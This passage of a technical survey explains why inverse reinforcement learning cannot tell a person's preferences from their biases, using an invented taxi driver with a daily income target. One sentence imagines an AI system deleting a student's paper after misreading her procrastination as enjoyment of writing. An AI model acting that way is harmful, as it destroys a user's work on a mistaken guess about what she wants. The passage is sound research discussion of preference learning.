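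The driver's decision to go to work doesn't show which kind of driver he is. Over the whole slow day, the first driver earns $240 for effort worth $540, a net loss of $300. He would do better to stay home if a day off cost him nothing, but if it counts as falling $240 short of his target, it costs him $480, and he is better off working.

The difference matters when actions start leading to different states. Suppose passengers in the last hour pay by card, and the driver doesn't count that money until tomorrow. He would still be at $220 when he went home. With the original reward, driving would lower his total reward by 34 and he would still lose 40 for the shortfall, so he would go home at once. With the shaped reward, driving is still worth 6, so he would carry on. An observer who had learned the shaped reward from ordinary days would wrongly predict that a driver who dreads a shortfall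 would keep driving.

Rawat and Rust describe a similar failure in a simulated four-legged robot. One training method learned a reward that depended on how the robot's body originally moved, and the robot failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. The robot learned to crawl when they used a method designed to separate the reward from how the body moved.

Other predictions are the same under both columns. A free dinner worth $10 for anyone who drives the last hour would add 10 to the top row of each, making the driver more willing to keep driving in either case.

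Economists often choose between such columns by assuming they know one action's payoff in every state. If they set the payoff from going home to zero, only the shaped reward is left, whether or not the driver dreads a shortfall. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong assumption still allows a perfect fit.

More varied observations can replace the assumption. Watching the driver on card-payment days would distinguish the two columns. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose where actions lead needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward, apart from its units and an added constant. The proof holds only if the person acts optimally in every experiment.

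### The same model in economics and machine learning

Economists found the same ambiguity in their own models. John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, studied dynamic discrete choice, in which economists infer preferences from a series of choices by people who plan ahead. Buchholz and colleagues' model of when drivers stop belongs to this family. Rawat and Rust show that its standard form and a leading form of IRL consist of the same three equations. One is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ, and the other two are

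Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [average of V(s′)]

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Q is the value of an action and V is the value of being free to choose.

Economists derive these equations from random payoffs that only the driver can see. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, doesn't need hidden payoffs. The researcher chooses features of a shift, such as income and hours, and looks for the most random policy whose average totals for those features match the driver's. That policy satisfies the same equations, with a weighted sum of the features as the reward. Fitting the economists' model by maximum likelihood also matches the driver's average totals, so the two methods give the same weights.

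A machine-learning researcher who used the same states, features and assumptions as Buchholz and colleagues would therefore learn no more about income targets than they did. To learn more, she would have to add a target to the reward, just as an economist would have to.

The equivalence doesn't hold for Bayesian IRL, an earlier method that uses the Boltzmann formula for the current choice but values the future as if the driver will always take the option with the highest Q. Suppose he will later choose between two options worth $30 each. If σ is 14.65, as Buchholz and colleagues estimated for one group of drivers, V is about $40, because he can wait to see which option suits him better on the day. In Bayesian IRL, V is $30. The two methods could therefore produce different estimates of effort costs from the same trips.

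The equations also show that choices reveal only the difference in value between actions. If the driver stops 27 percent of the time in some state and σ is $5, carrying on must be worth $5 more than stopping. The record doesn't show whether the two are worth $5 and $0 or $105 and $100. Buchholz and colleagues' model has 1,200 states with two actions in each, so even with perfect records, an economist would have to work out 2,400 rewards from 1,200 stopping probabilities. If she knew the payoff from stopping in every state, the discount factor, σ and the driver's expectations, she could solve for the remaining 1,200 rewards.

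Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a reward that fits behaviour perfectly without explaining it. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the driver takes it. In the state where he stops 27 percent of the time, the reward is about −1.3 for stopping and −0.3 for carrying on. With σ at 1, these rewards make the future worth exactly zero in every state and reproduce his behaviour exactly, but they mean only that he likes doing whatever he usually does.

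*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls identification the "defining challenge" for econometricians. It says that researchers in reinforcement learning, who can often generate their own data in a simulator, worry more about computing time. An ambiguous reward may be good enough for prediction. Ziebart and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths held back for testing.

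### Wrong expectations and impatience

Suppose a driver values every dollar equally, would pay $18 to avoid any hour of work, and leases his cab for 12 hours. He wrongly believes that once he has taken $240 in a day, he will find almost no more passengers. On a day when he can earn $20 an hour, he works all 12 hours and makes $240, because each hour earns him $2 more than he would pay to avoid it. On a day when he can earn $40 an hour, he also makes $240, but goes home after six hours because he expects to earn almost nothing in the seventh.

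An observer who assumes the driver knows what the seventh hour would bring will conclude that $40 above the target is worth at most $18 to him, and that $20 below it is worth at least $18. The observer will then estimate λ to be at least 2, even though the driver has no loss aversion. The observer can't correct this estimate by recording more such days. The driver won't discover his own mistake about the seventh hour either, because he always goes home.

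The observer assumes that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust note that many recent IRL methods depend on this assumption without stating it. These methods learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating what each action leads to. But the transitions record what happened to the driver, which may not be what he expected.

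If an economist already knows the reward, she can infer the beliefs instead. In a study of professional tennis cited by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred each player's beliefs about where to serve. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained why the players served suboptimally. With taxi drivers, the economist is unsure of both the reward and the beliefs.

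Impatience causes a similar problem. IRL researchers usually assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away might have a weight of 1/(1 + t). Hyperbolic discounting fits experiments on people better, and it can represent people changing their minds as time passes.

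In one example, a person who discounts delayed outcomes is deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, and the benefits 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining and exercising looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising and its benefits are together worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

His behaviour depends on how he handles the conflict. A "resolute" person joins and exercises anyway, a "naïve" one joins and then goes home, and a "sophisticated" one never joins because he foresees that he would go home. All three have the same rewards and discounting.

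Now suppose the observer knows that the person is naïve and knows exactly how he discounts. The person joins and doesn't exercise. Either column below explains this.

| | Wants to be fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits afterwards | 30 | 0 |

In both columns, joining looks worth 1 beforehand and exercising looks worth −1 afterwards, so this person would act the same way with either, even if his choices were noisy. Without the discounting, the person in the first column should exercise, for a total of 13, while the one in the second should keep his membership but not exercise.

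Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Suppose an observer wants to find a person's best policy under exponential discounting at some rate γ. Unless the person gives the next step exactly the weight γ relative to the present, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy. This holds for noisy versions of all three types, in nearly every environment where the task must end within a fixed number of steps. If a driver plans each morning to work late on good days and then goes home at $240, an observer therefore can't tell from the records whether he lacks patience or just likes making plans.

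### When nobody knows how the driver decides

Armstrong and Mindermann don't assume that the observer knows the planner. They start with an observer who already has perfect knowledge of the person's policy and of the environment. The observer has to split that policy, π, into a planner p and a reward function R that produce it together:

p(R) = π

Every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because a planner could ignore its reward function and always return π. A driver who stops work after earning $240 could therefore love money, hate it or care only about the colour of his cab.

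They then use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the observer has no safe choice. If any reward function is possible, then for every policy the observer might choose, there is a reward for which it loses at least half as much as it would from the worst possible mistake. Suppose an app estimates that the schedules it can offer the driver are worth anything from 0 to 300 points to him, and it picks one worth 200. He loses 100 points compared with the best schedule if the estimates are right, and 200 if he wants exactly the opposite. A schedule worth 150 limits the loss to 150 either way, and no other schedule has a smaller worst-case loss.

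The table gives five ways to split the invented driver's behaviour on the $20 and $40 days, and the advice that follows from each reward.

| Reward | Planner | Advice from the app |
|---|---|---|
| Fares minus effort, with a charge for each dollar short of $240 | Takes the best action | Keep stopping at $240 |
| Fares minus effort | Follows a rule of thumb and stops at $240 | Work longer on good days than on slow ones |
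| The first row's reward with every sign reversed | Takes the worst action | Drive all day with the roof light off |
| Zero for everything | Stops at $240 out of fixed habit | Anything |
| One point for each decision that follows the $240 rule | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Never break the rule |

The last two rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, as is the last row with both its reward and planner reversed. The last row is also close to the reward Rawat and Rust describe, which fits perfectly but explains nothing.

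### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The natural response is that the roof-light explanation is ridiculous and a sensible observer would prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Their argument has four steps.

1. Take the shortest planner and reward that fit. Running that planner on that reward produces the policy, so a program for the policy alone need be only slightly longer.
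2. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the fixed habit, these lines set the reward to zero and tell the planner to follow the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.
3. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes about two minus signs, so the right pair always has an opposite of nearly the same length.
4. The right pair is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

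Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps, given a suitable programming language, and conjecture the fourth, which they support with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people really want would have to separate the bias from the taste for chocolate, item by item and person by person. In the driver's case, Reck and Seibold's choice of whether to count his gains and losses as real is extra information of this kind, because it determines whether his target is a preference or a mistake, even though his trips are the same either way.

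A critic can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. Human behaviour is enormously complicated, and the shortest program for it might well work by representing what the person wants and how they pursue it. The right pair would then be the shortest, and the degenerate ones would be slightly longer because they are built from it. That the right pair is complicated doesn't show that something else is simpler. The same argument would also count against using simplicity in physics, where physicists still find it useful even though a blank starting point and a "law" listing everything that ever happens would fit the facts as well as the real laws do.

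This is a good objection to the claim that simplicity must lead to a degenerate pair, but a weaker reason to rely on simplicity when advising the driver. Two physical theories that agree about every possible experiment are interchangeable for prediction. But the pairs in the table agree about everything the driver does on these days and still lead to opposite advice, so whether the app helps or harms him would depend on a few symbols of program length.

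How many extra symbols are needed also depends on the programming language. Under the usual way of converting length into probability, each extra bit halves the odds, so an explanation that is ten bits longer starts about a thousand times less likely. That would count against the reversed driver in a language whose built-in planner maximises rewards, but in his favour in one whose built-in planner minimises them. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the right pair could be the shortest of all in a contrived language. They require a "reasonable" language, in which their few extra lines are short, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

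Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the fixed habit among the simplest pairs. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the driver who wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's favours the one who gets a point for following the rule. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex rules out both drivers, but allows one who acts from habit in some situations and gets points for following the rule in others.

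### Why more trip records don't help

More records can rule out particular explanations. On a day that pays $50 an hour, the loss-averse driver with λ at 3 works nine hours and earns $450, while the driver with the fixed habit stops at $240. If the real driver earns $450, the fixed-habit explanation is wrong.

If the records rule out a simple habit, an observer can always replace it with a more elaborate one, such as stopping at $240 except on very good days. As the records cover more kinds of day, the list of exceptions grows, and "does what a loss-averse driver would do" becomes a much shorter description. This favours loss aversion as a way of predicting what the driver will do, but doing what a loss-averse driver would do can itself be a habit. A driver with a reward of zero, whose planner calculates what a loss-averse driver would do and then does it, fits every record equally well and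 takes only a few more symbols to describe.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the driver would do in every situation, so their result covers every experiment anyone could run on his behaviour. Amin and Singh solved a different problem, in which the observer knows that the driver is rational and can therefore rule out rewards by watching him in new situations. If the planner could be anything, new observations can't rule out any reward, because for each reward there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour.

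### Psychology as a source of constraints

People work out what others want all the time, and they often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They see their result as "no reason for despair" and hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what someone wants.

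Psychology can supply some of them. People get tired, want money for what it buys, make arithmetic mistakes and don't reliably pick the worst option available. Anyone who accepts this can discard the last three rows of the table, but not the first two, because psychologists have found both loss aversion and rules of thumb in many experiments. A psychologist who knows how common each one is could tell the app which is more likely, but she would first have had to decide which behaviour in those experiments was a mistake.

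People also judge rationality differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known lottery puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The driver's opinion of his target might be just as changeable. His words are also behaviour. An observer who believes him when he says he hates falling short has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so, which is reasonable but which the observer can't confirm from his trips.

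Some researchers hope to derive the planner from evolution, by treating biases as the best use of a limited brain in the conditions where it evolved. A daily target might then be a simple substitute for a calculation that is too hard to do in traffic. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this approach is extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Researchers therefore have to work with simplified planners, which can lead them to the wrong reward.

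When a person's actions don't show what he wants, looking inside his head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, though he has been betting as if he does. Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites for this hand. Someone who could read the procedure in her head, and knew what each part of it stood for, could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner.

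A brain scan of the taxi driver might show that he compares his takings with $240 before he goes home. He might do this out of habit or because he dreads falling short. To tell which, a neuroscientist would need to know what dread looks like on the scan, and she couldn't learn that by observing when he stops driving.

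## Learning rewards with an assumed or estimated model of bias

Suppose an engineer building the scheduling app assumes that the invented driver is rational and values every dollar equally. On the $40 day he turns down a seventh hour, so she infers that he would need at least $40 to make up for the effort. On the $20 day he works a twelfth hour, so she infers that he needs at most $20 for that one. She has to conclude that the twelfth hour takes less effort than the seventh, even though he is more tired by then.

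If she draws a straight line through the two points, another hour after h hours costs 60 − (10/3)h dollars, and a whole shift of h hours costs 60h − (5/3)h² dollars. The possible shifts on the $40 day then compare as follows:

| Hours on the $40 day | Earnings | Inferred cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | $240 | $300 | −$60 |
| 12 | $480 | $480 | $0 |
| 15 | $600 | $525 | $75 |

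The six-hour shift he actually chose comes out as the worst possible. With these costs, the app would advise him to stay at home on the slow day and, if he could have the cab for 15 hours, to drive for all 15 on the good day. In reality, he gets more tired as he works. If we use the effort costs from the earlier welfare calculations, and a dollar above the target is worth 1 to him, the nine extra hours would bring in $360 for effort worth 495.

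The engineer went wrong partly because she looked at the last hour of each shift separately. If she assumes that the driver compares whole shifts, no effort costs will fit his choices. He prefers six hours to twelve on the $40 day, so he must think the extra six hours cost at least the $240 they would bring in. But he prefers twelve hours to six on the $20 day, so he must also think those six hours cost at most $120.

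A Boltzmann-rational planner can still fit these choices by treating them as errors. If six and twelve hours are the only options, the value of β that makes his two choices most likely is zero, which means he picks at random according to the model. The engineer would learn nothing about what he wants, although his behaviour is perfectly regular.

### Studies of real drivers

Researchers who have used IRL on real drivers also assumed that the drivers chose well. In *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues used location records from 17,877 taxis to study how drivers in Shenzhen look for passengers. They divided the city into 1,158 cells and the day into five-minute intervals. At each step a driver could stay in his cell or move to one of the eight around it. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pick-ups in the area, the distance from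 the driver's home and the time left until he usually finished work.

Pan and colleagues selected the drivers with the highest hourly earnings because their method needs people who have settled on a policy, and they thought these drivers were probably the most experienced. This selection would tend to exclude the invented driver, who makes $26.67 an hour over his two days but would make $30 if he worked nine hours on each. The features would also hide his target, because they leave out the day's income so far. They include his usual finishing time, so the method would count a habit of stopping at six o'clock as something he values.

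The study also describes learning as a change in preferences. New drivers who started in July 2016 raised their hourly earnings by up to 25 percent in six months. As drivers improved, their weights on features such as pick-ups and distance from the airport changed, while those on distance from home and usual working hours stayed the same. But a driver who starts going to the airport may have always wanted money and only recently learned how fast the queue there moves.

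In *A Joint Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Learning Model* (2020), Wu, Li and colleagues studied how drivers choose between carrying on and logging off, using a ride-hailing platform's records from March to July 2018. They assumed that drivers choose near-optimally, that logging off is worth zero, and that the reward for carrying on is a weighted sum of features such as hours and income. They then gave each driver's weights to a neural network, along with other information about the driver. This improved the network's predictions of future working time, income and similar outcomes by up to 13 percent.

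The weights can be useful for prediction whether or not they describe what a driver values. If one of the features is the day's income so far, it gets a negative weight, because the invented driver is more likely to log off when that income is high. This weight helps to predict when he will stop, but if the scheduling app treated it as one of his values, the app would steer him away from earning money.

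### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans show how an observer who assumes the wrong model of how a person plans can miss something the person cares about. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working on it lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing it brings a reward R, which shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice does it on the last.

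Hyperbolic discounting can explain the delay. Suppose R is about 2.5 and arrives the day after she works, and she gives tomorrow a weight of 1/2 and the day after a weight of 1/3. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow looks slightly better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She puts the task off every day until the last, when the only alternative is not doing it.

Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to her choices, adding one day at a time. The first assumes that she is rational apart from random errors. After six days of waiting, an observer using it is very confident that R is less than 1 and that she doesn't care about the task, so an assistant relying on this model might have cancelled the task on day six. When she finishes the task on the last day, the estimate of R returns to roughly where it started, because the model can explain the whole sequence only by assuming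 that she chooses largely at random. The second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength, and an observer using it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Checking predictions may not expose such a mistake. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring jobs is right on 99 percent of days, and could easily do better than one who understands the goal but gets a few details wrong. Taxi records have the same problem. In a shift of 22 trips, an observer who always predicts that the driver will carry on is right after 21 of them, or 95 percent, without knowing anything about why he stops.

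They suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. For the taxi driver, these would be his decisions around $240 on days with different pay. An observer could also look at finer details, since someone studying for an exam may study differently from someone studying for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans think this objection is reasonable but warn that the deeper model doesn't always predict better. In language modelling, for example, simple models that predicted each word from the words before it did better than models built on grammatical structure.

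### When the wrong planner does no harm

Every model of a person is wrong somewhere, so an engineer needs to know which errors are acceptable. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for an observer with unlimited data who assumes one planner while the person uses another. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to lead to the same best behaviour as the true reward, and their stricter standard also requires it to rank every possible policy in the same order. The table shows what must be true of the person for the inferred reward to meet each standard.

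| Planner the observer assumes | Same best behaviour | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | The assumption must be exactly right | Impossible, even if the assumption is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | The person fits the model, with any degree of randomness |

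The Boltzmann model is the most robust to errors about how people choose. An observer who assumes it can still learn the right policy from a driver with a systematic bias, as long as the bias never makes a wrong choice the most likely one. Suppose a driver's $240 target is a mistake, and he would do best to carry on after reaching it. If reaching it raises his chance of going home after a trip from 5 to 20 percent, he is still more likely to carry on, so the observer can learn the right policy. If he nearly always goes home at $240, his most common choice is wrong, and the observer is no longer guaranteed to learn the right policy.

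The condition is harder to meet when someone makes the same choice every 20 minutes. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model takes any chance of stopping below 50 percent to mean that carrying on is better. In New York's 2013 records, the chance was only 28 percent after about ten and a half hours. If that figure described one driver, the observer would conclude that he should keep driving. It is an average over drivers with different usual hours, so individual drivers may reach 50 percent much earlier, but an observer who pooled their records would miss this.

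Errors about the driver's situation or his patience can also be serious. Skalse and Abate prove that, with nearly any planner, an observer who has the wrong transition probabilities or the wrong discount factor can't be sure of recovering even the best behaviour. This follows from the reward shaping described in the previous section. Suppose an observer wrongly assumes that the driver gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before. She can't distinguish his true reward from one that also subtracts $10 for every further trip and $100 for going home, because one more trip before going home changes the total by −10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −100, the same as going home at once. If he doesn't discount at all, the second reward makes a trip that is really worth $5 to him appear to lose him $5, so the app sends him home.

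These results are about exact agreement, and according to the 2023 paper, a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to nearly correct behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate went on to measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, and they conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". Their results cover the worst case, so the error may be smaller in a particular case, but an engineer can't tell this from how well the model fits the behaviour.

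### Naming the bias in advance

The model that worked for Alice includes a specific bias of unknown strength. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, developed this approach for biases such as short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. The observer can infer the reward because she considers only a short list of possible planners. In Alice's case, the reward, discounting and noise level together have to explain both why Alice waited and why she worked in the end.

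The engineer could do the same for the taxi driver by adding a target of unknown size to her model of his planning. But a planner that always stops at $240 would fit his trips whatever he wanted, so she couldn't infer his reward from them. To estimate how much he dislikes driving, she would need days on which his reward overrode the target, such as a day when he was earning $15 an hour and gave up after six hours with $90.

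Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline and misses it because she thought the work would take two weeks. An observer who assumes that her problem is hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system that believed this might delete the paper so that she could enjoy writing it again.

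### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. After training the network to behave like a particular person, they could adjust the reward until the network's policy matched what the person did.

Unlimited data alone can't separate a planner from a reward, so both methods add assumptions. Both assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. One also assumes that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks, and learns the planner from those. The other also assumes that the person is close to rational. It first trains the network to copy an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the reward together.

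Shah and colleagues tested the methods on twelve simulated people moving around small grids with rewards on some of the squares. Six chose without noise: one was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, and the known-reward method was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. They then measured what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward.

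The known-reward method averaged 89.5 percent and the near-rational method 86.4 percent. The average was 79.7 percent when the network assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational, and 67.0 percent when it assumed that everyone was optimal. Learning the planner therefore helped, but the network was an imprecise planner. An exact planner that assumed optimal choice did better than either of the methods that learned the planner for all six people who chose without noise, including the five with biases. It did very badly on some of the noisy people, though, and averaged only 71.9 percent.

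The results also include an example of good predictions from a bad reward. Shah and colleagues checked how often each method correctly predicted a person's moves on new maps with the same rewards but different walls. The table shows the results for the optimal person.

| Method | Share of the maximum reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assuming optimal choice | 98.1% | 25.7% |
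| Learned planner, starting from near-rationality | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, using known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted moves best learned a useless reward, and the one that predicted them worst learned the best reward. An engineer who had only the prediction scores in the last column would therefore have picked the worst method. A method can score low on prediction and still learn what the person wants, because several moves are often equally good on these maps.

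To use known rewards with the taxi driver, the engineer would have to find tasks in which nobody doubts what he wants. The engineer might pay him to play a computer game in which only money is at stake, and learn his planner from how he plays. This works only if he plans a shift the way he plays the game, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The driver may, for example, have an income target at work but not in the game.

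A less obvious drawback of assuming near-rationality is that the engineer settles whether the target is a preference or a mistake when she chooses what the reward can depend on. The driver's behaviour is perfectly rational if the reward includes a penalty for each dollar short of $240. Without that penalty, it is a mistake that costs him 11 percent of his possible earnings. If the engineer lets the reward depend on the day's total, a method that starts from a rational planner will tend to put the target in the reward. If she doesn't, the method has to treat the target as a mistake.

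### Letting someone else supply the answer

An engineer who already knows the reward can estimate the bias directly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) does this for drivers who don't notice everything on the road. In its model, a driver decides which objects to pay attention to by weighing the effort of noticing each one against how much worse he would drive if he missed it. He may also have a bias, such as ignoring ice because he learned to drive in southern California. He then drives as if the objects he ignored didn't exist.

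They simulated 1,000 such drivers on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover three biases from 125 journeys per driver. The estimates were accurate for ice and cones but less so for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty in the simulation that even drivers with a bias towards ignoring parked cars usually notice them, so the bias has little effect on what they do. In a more realistic simulator that used traffic recorded on real roads, 80 journeys (12 minutes of driving) were enough to recover three other biases.

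Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who ignores ice by assuming that he likes driving on it. They used the true reward plus an adjustable bonus for ice, and also fitted the amount of noise and the discount rate. The simulated driver had crossed two patches of ice about equally often. The fitted driver crossed one and mostly avoided the other, and sometimes didn't reach his destination. A bad fit can therefore show that the model is missing a bias, as it did when no effort costs could explain both of the taxi driver's shifts. However, an engineer can always improve the fit by making the reward more complicated, and might then mistake the bias for a preference.

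All of these drivers were simulated, and the method relies on knowing the reward. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and biases together to future work. To apply the method to the taxi driver, the engineer would have to assume that he wants only money and rest. She could then estimate how much attention he pays to his running total, but she would already have decided that the total doesn't matter to him.

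In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model supplies the answer. If D is its estimate of the probability that a choice is biased, the training method sets

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the probability of bias at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, β is 0.018 for a choice that is 90 percent likely to be biased and 0.982 for one that is 10 percent likely to be, so three choices of the first kind together count for much less than one of the second.

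The experiments simulated biased people by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger set of questions, which covered about 30 biases, a model trained on these choices with β fixed at 1 gave the right answer 1.8 percent of the time. With the adjusted β it was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training. The improvement depended on the language model recognising the bias. The adjustment added over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the language model detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, but at most one point for four biases that it could barely detect.

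This method discards biased choices, but an observer with a model of the bias can learn from them. If the observer knows how Alice discounts the future, her delay is evidence about how much she cares. Lowering β for each day of delay would only have made the observer give her behaviour less weight.

The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, but defends its approach on the grounds that it reinterprets people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found them to be less rational. That wouldn't protect a driver who really minds falling short of his target, because psychologists have found loss aversion in many such experiments too.

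### Learning on the job and looking ahead

An observer could wait for the person to find the right answer instead of asking anyone for it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone improve with practice. The observer sees what the person does but not how well it turns out. What she can infer depends on how the person learns.

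Suppose first that the observer knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. She can then learn what is best for the person by copying the latest choice, but not how strongly the person prefers it. A driver who always works nights may love nights or be indifferent, and watching him for longer won't show which.

She can learn more from a person who is Boltzmann-rational and whose estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that she can recover how much better one option is than another from how often such a person chooses each. Suppose β is 0.2 per dollar and a new driver stays out late on half of his first 100 evenings and on 90 percent of the next 900. His overall rate is 86 percent, which implies that staying out is worth $9.08 more to him than going home. The true figure, based on the later evenings, is $10.99,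 and the estimate gets closer to it as the early mistakes become a smaller share of the record.

The method depends on people eventually correcting their mistakes. New York drivers did respond more to pay as they gained experience, so their later shifts are probably a better guide to what they want. But the invented driver may never learn that his target leaves him worse off, and an observer who relied on experience to remove mistakes would then have to treat the target as a preference.

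People may also plan badly because they look only a short way ahead. The earlier driver with no target is in Queens with three hours left. If he considers only the next trip, he goes home and gives up $15. An observer who assumes that he plans the whole evening will overestimate his dislike of the drive back by at least $15.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the planner's foresight vary with the situation. They learn a single reward and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps, such as two or ten, and uses a rough estimate for everything after that. A separate part of the model weights the policies differently in each situation. They assume that a person wants the same things however far ahead he looks, so any difference between the policies has to come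 from foresight.

Unlike most of the methods above, this one has been tested on real people. In one task, 52 participants crossed a simulated road on foot, and in another, 47 overtook cars on a simulated motorway. Kim and colleagues used some of the data to fit their model and the rest to test it.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly, crossing | Actions predicted correctly, overtaking |
|---|---|---|
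| IRL that assumes long-range planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL with varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved the predictions, but a program that copied people's actions still did better. The learned reward hardly changed. Its correlation with the reward from ordinary IRL was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, close to the correlations between repeated runs of the new method (about 0.80 and 0.87). Most of the improvement therefore came from a better description of how people plan, and there is little sign that the researchers learned anything new about what people wanted.

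The learned reward was at least more than a record of what people usually did. Kim and colleagues sorted the crossing task into ten kinds of traffic situation. The reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, although participants stood still more often in six. This makes sense if people want to get across the road but wait for a gap. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, though, so the study can't show whether the learned reward is correct.

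They also found that participants whose estimated foresight varied less tended to be more anxious, with a correlation of −0.30. If anxious people do adjust their planning less, this is independent evidence that the model measures something about the person. But the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for how well participants did in the task.

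### Putting loss aversion in the planner or in the reward

The engineer could combine loss aversion, noise and limited foresight in one model and estimate them all from the driver's records. She would still have to decide whether to put the loss aversion in his reward or in his planning. She could include the extra weight on dollars below $240 in his reward and assume that he plans well. Or she could define his reward as money minus effort and assume that his planner exaggerates the value of every dollar below $240. Both models give the same value for carrying on after each trip, and therefore the same chance of stopping. They fit any set of shifts equally well, with the same estimates of λ, the target and β.

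An observer who starts out 70 percent sure that a driver's income target is a mistake will still be 70 percent sure after seeing a million shifts. Her other assumptions can determine whether she concludes that it is a mistake or a genuine preference, but only because they favour one answer from the start.

| What the engineer assumes | Where the target goes |
|---|---|
| Income targeting is on her list of biases | The planner |
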